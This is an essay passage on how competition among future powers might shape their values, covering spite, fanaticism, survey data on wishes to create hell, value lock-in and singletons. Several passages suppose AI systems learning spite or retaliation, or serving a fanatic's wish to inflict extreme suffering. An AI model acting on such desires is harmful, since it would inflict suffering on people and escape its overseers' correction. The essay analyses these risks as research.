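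Deterrence is a more serious exception, because a power can benefit from threatening a terrible punishment without carrying it out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* gives the example of AI systems that learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone during training, the punishment never happens, so training can't correct its harshness. Similarly, suppose one power threatens lawbreakers with a fine, another threatens endless torture, and both threats work perfectly. Neither power has to punish anyone, so competition can't favour the milder one. The difference appears only when circumstances change and somebody breaks the law.

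A ruler who wanted only obedience would not need real victims, because a convincing fake would deter people just as well. Belief alone may influence behavior. Christianity Today (2019) mentions research linking belief in hell, Satan and other supernatural evil to more cooperation and less selfishness, though it also found harmful effects. A ruler who insists on real suffering when a fake would work must want something more than deterrence.

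Many people seem to want punishment for its own sake, even where it has no use. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a general wish to harm others is rare, while a wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. This wish probably evolved because punishment deters, but deterrence doesn't seem to guide people's decisions. A review of research on revenge found that people deciding on a punishment care more about whether it fits the offence than whether it will prevent another. In experimental games, they also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

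Competition could do the same to AI systems, and a desire to harm could also develop because it deters rivals. If others can see that a power would enjoy revenge, they will be more careful not to provoke it, much as they gave way to the visibly greedy power in the earlier example. Training that rewards whichever system comes first can also encourage harm. Suppose the attacker loses 1 unit in an attack and its victim loses 3. If the attacker has only one rival, it gains 2 units on that rival. But if it has nine rivals and attacks one, the average rival loses only a third of a unit, so the attacker falls behind the average by two thirds. This motive for harm therefore weakens as the number of equal powers grows.

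The Center on Long-Term Risk defines spite as an intrinsic desire to frustrate what others want, which is broader than a desire for suffering. Burning down a rival's factories, for example, might fully satisfy a spiteful power. Spite becomes an agential suffering risk when the power wants its victims to suffer, or when making them suffer is the surest way to get what it wants.

Cruelty towards a shared enemy might also hold a society together. But war, religion and ordinary patriotism can create loyalty without torture, so a society that needed only cohesion would not need cruelty. Its members, however, may benefit personally from being cruel. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes "purity spirals", in which people compete to prove their commitment by taking ever more extreme measures, as in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Anyone who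 suggested executing enemies instead of torturing them might look like a traitor. The definition of an enemy may also keep expanding, so that there is always someone left to punish.

A purity spiral works like an arms race inside a single society. Each member is safer being a little crueller than the others, but the society as a whole grows weaker. Rival societies should eventually overtake it, but that could take centuries, and it might never happen if the society has no strong rivals.

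### Conquerors and fanatics

Althaus and colleagues count fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of mass killing since 1800. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule of the Congo, driven mainly by greed, and the First World War, driven mainly by competition between great powers. A commenter on their essay objected that people can commit atrocities without much ideology. He argued that a cure for fanaticism would prevent another Hitler but not another Genghis Khan, because the Mongols simply wanted an empire and didn't think their enemies were evil.

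Althaus replied that the worst future risks come from fanatics and malevolent people, because a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. A conqueror could also reconsider his aims and make deals. Suppose a conqueror's labour camp adds 1 unit to his output, and a humane neighbour would give up 5 units to see it closed. If the neighbour gives him between 1 and 5 units to close it, both are better off. Carlsmith's power maximisers are conquerors in this sense. Nobody could persuade them to give up expansion, but they would close a camp if the deal helped them expand faster. However, a conqueror who learns that his neighbour will make such deals has a reason to open more camps.

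Fanatics are harder to bargain with, because they may regard eternal punishment as just and any compromise as a betrayal. Some groups with different values can share resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom could together create a society of blissful, wise beings. But no arrangement could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to eliminate. Outsiders also have little reason to trust fanatics' promises, so even a deal that suited both sides might fail.

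Reflection may not help either. Under some proposals, advanced AI would act on what its users would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics may wish to be more devout and unwavering, and may see any change of belief as heresy. An AI system that faithfully served a fanatic's considered wishes could therefore still deliberately create extreme suffering.

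If this distinction is right, the convergence arguments point towards the less dangerous kind of ruler, because competition rewards conquest and fanatical punishment usually uses up the conqueror's resources. But real rulers often mix the two. Stalin's secret police tortured people into confessing to imaginary treason. This helped to keep the population afraid, but the cruelty of such systems often seemed to exceed what control required. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of it a regime would have continued if nothing had threatened it.

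### How many people would create a hell?

To find out how common the desire for extreme punishment is, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed the 1,084 who passed two attention checks and met other tests of data quality. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale:

- If there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
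- If they could create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", they would.
- The world should have such a system.

Two further questions tested whether people meant it. One asked how long the most evil people should experience "extreme, unbearable pain", with eleven options from "Not at all" to "Forever". The other asked what proportion of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers called participants "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" and gave a proportion of at least 1%.

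| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create the system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have the system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

Random clicking can't explain these results by itself. Someone who answered every question at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing about hell, a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever" and a 99% chance of giving a proportion of at least 1%. The chance of doing all three is about 4%, well below the lowest figure for the hell statement.

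But people can answer carelessly without answering randomly. Althaus and colleagues acknowledge that someone rushing through the survey might treat every question about evil people as a chance to express disapproval. The wording encourages this because the statements refer to "evil" or "deserving" people without saying who they are. A person thinking of Hitler could give the same answer as a person thinking of everyone who rejects their religion. The question about proportions helps to separate them. More than half of the participants answered at least 1% of humanity, which is about 80 million people, and a quarter answered 7% or more, although many people are bad at judging small percentages.

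The comparison between countries is weaker still. The final sample averages about 180 people per country, so chance could easily shift a result of 12% by five points in either direction. The researchers recruited British and American participants through one website and those in the other four countries through another. In Pakistan, only 13% of participants passed the quality tests. Of those who passed, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 10.5% also chose "Forever" and gave a proportion of at least 1%. Online participants also don't represent their countries. In the main American sample, 39% were atheists or agnostics, far more than in representative surveys.

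The survey is decent evidence that a noticeable minority will endorse eternal torture in the abstract, but poor evidence about how many would act on that view, because no participant had to pay for a hell, build one or watch anyone suffer in it. Most would probably recoil if they had to, but advanced AI could remove some of that protection by letting people act on a wish almost as easily as they answer a survey.

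### A common cause that doesn't need competition

The minority appeared in all six countries, despite their different religions and governments. Most people in two of them, Britain and China, are atheists or agnostics, so belief in a literal hell can't fully explain it. Christianity and Islam also reserve the final judgement for God, and Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell. The desire to see wrongdoers suffer probably has deeper roots in human psychology.

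Every power with human rulers would inherit the roots of the desire to retaliate, and AI systems could acquire that desire by learning from people who retaliate even when it does them no good. Rivals' values could therefore go wrong in the same way without any arms race or shortage of resources.

As with competition, the correlation comes from our uncertainty about the common cause, which here is how readily people would act on these wishes once technology made it easy.

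Suppose there is a 90% chance that people mostly hold back, and each power then has a 5% chance of punitive rule. In the other 10% of cases, cheap technology or a persuasive ideology brings the desire out everywhere, and each power's chance rises to 55%. The overall chance for each power is still 10%, but the correlation between powers is 0.25, so ten powers count as only 3.1 independent ones. The chance that all ten become punitive is about 1 in 4,000, compared with 1 in 10 billion if they were independent.

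Those ten powers might disagree about who deserved to suffer. One might punish heretics, another believers, and a third the members of some hated class or nation. However varied their creeds, averaging would still fail, because each power would make some group suffer.

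## What could keep rivals' values from converging?

Much of the pressure on rivals to adopt similar values comes from competition, but some kinds of competition make their values diverge. Changing how powers compete would not, however, remove a desire that all of them inherit from human nature.

Powers that need different resources can coexist even if one is stronger. In a standard model from ecology, a species stops growing when its own numbers, plus some fraction of its rival's, reach the limit its surroundings can support. The fraction measures how much their needs overlap. Suppose the limit is 100 for species A and 80 for species B. If the fraction is 0.5, A settles at 80 and B at 40. If the fraction is 0.9, A grows to 100, which counts as 90 against B's limit of 80, and B dies out. B survives whenever the fraction is below 0.8.

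Future powers might occupy different niches, with one living on planets and another running digital minds in the cold between the stars. This would preserve a difference in values only if the niches favored different values. If living on planets didn't favor kindness, a harsher power that also wanted planets could displace kind planet-dwellers.

Variety can also survive when no power beats all the others. Suppose raiders overrun traders, traders outgrow a closed fortress state, and the fortress state wears down raiders who attack it. Each power's growth rate rises with the share of the world held by the power it beats and falls equally with the share held by the power that beats it. If the three start with 50%, 30% and 20% of the world, their shares cycle forever, each moving between about 18% and 52%.

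That balance is delicate. War destroys things, so the losers usually lose more than the winners gain. In the model, this makes the swings in the powers' sizes grow until one power is so small that a little bad luck eliminates it. If the fortress state is eliminated first, nobody is left to stop the raiders from overrunning the traders, and a single power ends up with everything.

### When it pays to be different

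Markets can reward a firm simply for being unlike its rivals. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models people who use the same AI tool to make things such as slogans or pictures. Each possible product has a value, and people who make the same one each get less for it. The tool ranks the products from best to worst. Users can make its answers more adventurous or less so, but they can't change the ranking.

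In Raghavan's simplest example, one product is worth 3, another is worth 2, and players who choose the same product split its value. A lone player would always choose the better one. If two players did, each would get 1.5 and nobody would make the product worth 2. If one player chooses the better product with probability *p*, the other can expect 3 − 1.5*p* from choosing it too and 1 + *p* from choosing the other product. These are equal when *p* is 0.8, so in equilibrium each player chooses the better product 80% of the time. The same reasoning gives the other figures in the table.

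| Players | How often each chooses the better product | What would be best for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 68% | 55% |
| Very many | 60% | 50% |

Raghavan proves that the pattern is general. In his model, adding players or penalizing duplication more harshly makes the equilibrium more varied. The equilibrium is usually still less varied than is best for the group, because players who choose the better product ignore the loss they cause each other. But the best possible outcome is never worth more than twice the equilibrium.

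He tested the model with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Six small language models played 25 rounds, mostly under a milder rule that let players who gave the same answer split the point. Players could adjust a language model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Higher temperatures produced more wrong answers but fewer duplicates. The temperature at which no player had reason to change it rose with the number of players.

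Competition also changed which model was best. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi 3.5 only 68%. But Llama mostly repeated the same valid answer, while Phi's varied more, so Phi did better when there were enough opponents. When players could choose between the two, a clear majority in the larger groups chose Phi. Whichever two models Raghavan paired, both kept some users once the group was large enough. He suggests that a developer may do better by filling a gap left by existing tools than by building the tool most people would prefer.

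Contests for power only partly resemble this market. Raghavan notes that some markets reward similarity, as when a gallery wants a collection in one style. War often rewards similarity too, because allies fight better with compatible weapons. A missile also still works if the enemy has the same one.

The players in his model also have the same aim, to score. Like the plankton in Millidge's example, they differ only in how they pursue it, and differences of that kind don't make averaging more useful.

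Competition for people comes closer to rewarding different values. Suppose ten states have equal populations, and 5% of the people in each harsh state would leave if they could. If nine states are harsh, the one gentle state can grow by 45% through migration. If five are harsh, each gentle state can grow by only 5%. A state therefore gains more from being gentle when few others are, which makes gentleness hard to eliminate.

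There is some evidence of such a pull. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that over 70% of Chinese science and engineering PhDs stay in the United States after graduating, and that Russia has lost many talented people since 2022. But the most oppressive regimes close their borders, as North Korea does, and a state that relied on machines to do its work might not care who left.

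### Ending the contest early

Rivals' values could also stay different if the contest stops before selection has made them much more alike. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the far future, the philosopher William MacAskill describes two ways this could happen. Defenders could gain a lasting advantage, or AI could enforce a fixed set of rules.

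If defence remains much easier than attack even after technology stops improving, weak powers can keep what they have indefinitely. Assadi compares them to the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands. Farmers displaced such peoples across the continents, but couldn't reach the islands for thousands of years. In space, distance might protect everyone in this way. Eventually, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so far that nothing can travel between them.

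The timing of a freeze matters a great deal for averaging. In the earlier example of ten powers whose growth rates differ slightly, a freeze would preserve most of their variety if it came after a century, but almost none if it came after 2,000 years.

MacAskill thinks the division of space could come soon after advanced AI. He estimates that the Sun puts out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If each system went to whoever arrived first, whichever powers were strongest at the time would own nearly everything. An auction would favour the richest instead. Either way, rivals would have reason to compete hardest just before ownership was fixed, when a small lead could become permanent.

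MacAskill draws on an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman to explain how a government could use AI to keep its values from changing. The government would train an AI system to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the system control of the police and the army. The government would also store copies of the original system in many places. As the working system learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that the goals were still the same. Two governments could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military systems would obey it.

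Rulers could also lock in the values of their people. MacAskill imagines Stalin making copies of himself until every official, policeman and soldier was Stalin. Rulers who could design citizens to share their goals might not even need surveillance. Even a free society could entrench its current morals by designing children and digital minds to share them.

None of this has to be ready at the start. A government that can hold power for ten years may use that time to secure the next twenty, and those years to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects that about a third of the variance in the long-run future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

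Hanson doubts that values can be locked in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values, and that software decays too. He also thinks that even a power that ruled everything humans had settled would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Assadi notes that AI systems could correct errors in their stored values and that people could reset a system whose goals had drifted, which is in effect a reply to Hanson's first point. Firms have no perfect copy of their founders to consult, so their history is weak evidence about an institution that has one. But the people in charge would have to decide to use the copy, and they may have come to prefer the newer values.

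A freeze would preserve bad values along with good ones, because strong defences would protect any cruel power that existed at the time as well as they protected the rest. Althaus and colleagues point out in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian fanatical regimes. Foreign armies brought down Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. If no army could cross a border, the only method that has worked against such regimes would no longer be possible.

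Other powers might also choose not to act. They may see intervention as a kind of colonialism, or doubt that a cruel regime's digital victims are conscious. Althaus and colleagues don't recommend crushing fanatics regardless of the consequences, because that policy would make war more likely.

Whether an early freeze is good depends on which values competition would have favored. If competition makes powers crueller, stopping it early prevents a great deal of suffering. If cruelty puts a power at a disadvantage, more competition would eventually have eliminated it. But when the disadvantage is small, that can take thousands of years, so waiting for it would be a poor plan.

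### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution

Bostrom looks for ways to protect eudaemonic agents, who still enjoy things like art and friendship, rather than rely on the contest ending by itself. One way is to stop fitness-maximisers from ever appearing. That would mean banning most experiments and self-improvement, since people's aims can shift as they learn, and he thinks such a static society would be undesirable. The people who already want to multiply above all else would also have to disappear, and he sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about.

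He prefers to change which ways of life succeed. A government could ban the practices that threaten eudaemonic agents, but many of these practices are productive, so he thinks taxes and subsidies would be more efficient. In the earlier example, the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 4% a year and the reinvestors' by 5%. If the two groups are equally rich, taxing the reinvestors' wealth by 0.5% a year and giving the money to the eudaemonic agents, who save it, makes both groups' wealth grow by 4.5%.

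Eudaemonic agents don't have to wage war on everyone else, because they need only a niche where their way of life is the most successful one. Outside that niche, beings with no inner life could still be useful to them, as many animal species are useful to people.

Bostrom doubts that private generosity could replace the tax. Suppose each pound given to a conservation fund produces £10 of benefit, spread evenly over a million people who want eudaemonic life to continue. The group gains far more than the gift costs, but the donor gets back only a thousandth of a penny per pound. Each person therefore has reason to leave the giving to others.

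A power that taxed its reinvestors this way would still lose ground to an untaxed neighbour growing by 5% a year. Its share of the world would fall from half to 1% in about 920 years. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. This singleton could be fairly minimal, protecting a few basic rules and otherwise leaving people alone. It could keep distant colonies loyal by giving all the colonists it sent out a desire to obey those rules and to pass that desire on to their successors.

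Assadi thinks powers might manage something similar without a government above them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, found a way to share their waters without overfishing them. They limited licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for starting positions and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. On a much larger scale, countries agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

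Restraining competition between great powers would be harder, because secrecy and mistrust already make bargains between rivals difficult. Assadi discusses possible solutions, such as having each state deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it cheats, or having rivals jointly build robots to enforce their treaties.

Jointly built machines have their own dangers. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, asked entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked legitimate but could be used to cheat. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a state could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

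Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a stable alliance, so he and Assadi may disagree less than it seems. An alliance's effect on averaging depends on how much its members still decide for themselves. If a treaty limits armies and growth but lets ten powers govern their own territory as they like, their values still count as ten draws, whereas a treaty that dictates how everyone must live reduces them to one.

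### The dangers of restraining competition

Carlsmith suggests in his talk that such restraint might require powers to ban anyone from creating agents with power-maximising values, and to limit space settlement, reproduction, new technology and military strength. Enforcement would be hard because competition happens at every level, including between factions inside a government.

The prospect frightens him and reminds him of the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The people in charge might become tyrants, or just complacent and incompetent, as monopolies often do. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint, at least on power maximisers.

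An audience member suggested a narrower rule that would allow every kind of value except the desire for endless growth. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if power maximisers turned out to be the only serious threat. A rule against deliberate cruelty could be equally narrow. Averaging would only spread cruelty more evenly, but this rule could also reduce the amount of it in the world.

Somebody has to enforce the rule. Suppose ten independent powers each have a 10% chance of being cruel, and a world authority could cut that to 2%, but with a 5% chance that cruel people take over the authority and use it to control the world. Creating the authority would lower the average share of the world in cruel hands from 10% to 6.9%, but it would raise the chance that cruel powers hold at least nine tenths of the world from about 1 in 110 million to about 1 in 20.

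Someone who counts only expected suffering should accept that bargain if the chance of a takeover is below about 8%, but someone who mainly fears a wholly cruel world should refuse it. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance to within a few percentage points, which is a good reason to be wary of the idea.

Assadi has similar worries about efforts to prevent value erosion. He measures how tractable the problem is by how much the best achievable effort would reduce its probability. That reduction may be small. If competition shapes history more than leaders' decisions do, our own decisions probably won't change much either. Suppose an effort cuts the chance of value erosion from 10% to 9% but adds two percentage points to the chance of a permanent tyranny. Unless value erosion is at least twice as bad as the tyranny, we would be better off not trying.

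Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a worldwide tyranny might never end, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi suggests that agreements between many powers may be more promising than a world government.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that competition may make values converge in the long run, but that central bodies strong enough to regulate it would probably do so much faster. He is reviewing *What We Owe the Future*, in which MacAskill recommends a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible and discusses international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Hanson suspects that many people support limits on competition because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose.

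Hanson's objection is stronger when selection is slow, because a small growth advantage can take thousands of years to spread, whereas a world regulator could impose a single moral code within a generation. There are signs of such convergence even without a world government. Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning. The objection is weaker for digital minds that can double in number every few days, because selection among them could act faster than any regulator.

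A rule that limits only the size of powers needn't favour any particular values. If no power may hold more than 20% of the world, the squares of their shares can't add up to more than 0.2, so the effective number of powers will always be at least five if they are independent. But the body that enforced the limit would have to be stronger than any power it might need to break up, and that strength would make it worth capturing.

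### How a singleton would get its values

A singleton has no rivals to keep up with, so competition would not stop it from being kind or cruel. If its values were bad, no other power would balance them. Those values would not be chosen at random, though. A singleton that came to power by defeating its rivals would have values that had already been through a contest.

Seizing control of the world appeals to some people more than others. Althaus and colleagues argue in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that kind, open-minded people would rarely attempt a violent coup and would probably be bad at it. MacAskill expects the people likely to become world dictators to be unusually prone to sadism, narcissism, manipulation and psychopathy.

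Suppose 10% of the people in a position to try to take over are cruel. If half of the cruel ones try, but only a tenth of the rest do, and every attempt has the same chance of success, the winner will be cruel 36% of the time. If the cruel ones also succeed twice as often, the figure is 53%. Althaus and colleagues think the real gap in willingness may be modest, because AI could make it possible to take over with little bloodshed, which would tempt people who would never start a war.

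A country might also win mainly by getting rich first. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's output to about 15%. A similar leap today could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. This kind of contest would favor whatever made a country inventive and productive at the right moment, though luck would also matter a lot. Since liberal democracies produce most of the world's output, they would have better odds in this contest than in one decided by coups. But a democracy that won could still fall to a coup afterwards, and its global dominance would then pass to whoever led the coup.

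The winner could also be a coalition. Bostrom imagines a general war in which eudaemonic agents and their more efficient rivals fight on both sides. Advanced minds might be able to prove that their commitment to an alliance was permanent. As the coalitions bargained for support, some eudaemonic agents would join the eventual winners on favorable terms that would protect them forever. Some of the variety could survive this way, though Bostrom regards the war as a wasteful and risky way to reach a singleton that everyone could have agreed on at the start.

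An agreement would reflect the same balance of strength as a war, but with a different spread of outcomes. If two states agree that one of them would win a war 60% of the time, they can give it about 60% of what they would fight over, without fighting. Similarly, a cruel power with a 10% chance of conquering the world might get a tenth of it in a settlement. Its expected share is the same as in a war, but it gets that share for certain instead of having a 10% chance of ruling everybody. A singleton formed by agreement can therefore keep the benefit of averaging, which one formed by conquest destroys.

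Negotiators could also do better than dividing the world in proportion to strength by offering conquerors something in return for giving up cruel practices, though fanatics might refuse. But if most of the powers wanted to punish the same despised group, they might agree to do it together.

The timing of an agreement between the powers also matters. Bargaining strength comes from earlier competition, so a late agreement would mostly reflect the values of the powers that competition had favoured.

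Even a fair agreement would create an office more valuable than any in history, and ambitious people would compete for it. Bostrom accepts that a singleton must control its internal politics well enough to stop challengers from overturning its constitution. MacAskill's constitutional AI might eventually be able to stop them. But until that AI was running, anyone who seized the office could rewrite the constitution, and the AI would then enforce the new version permanently.
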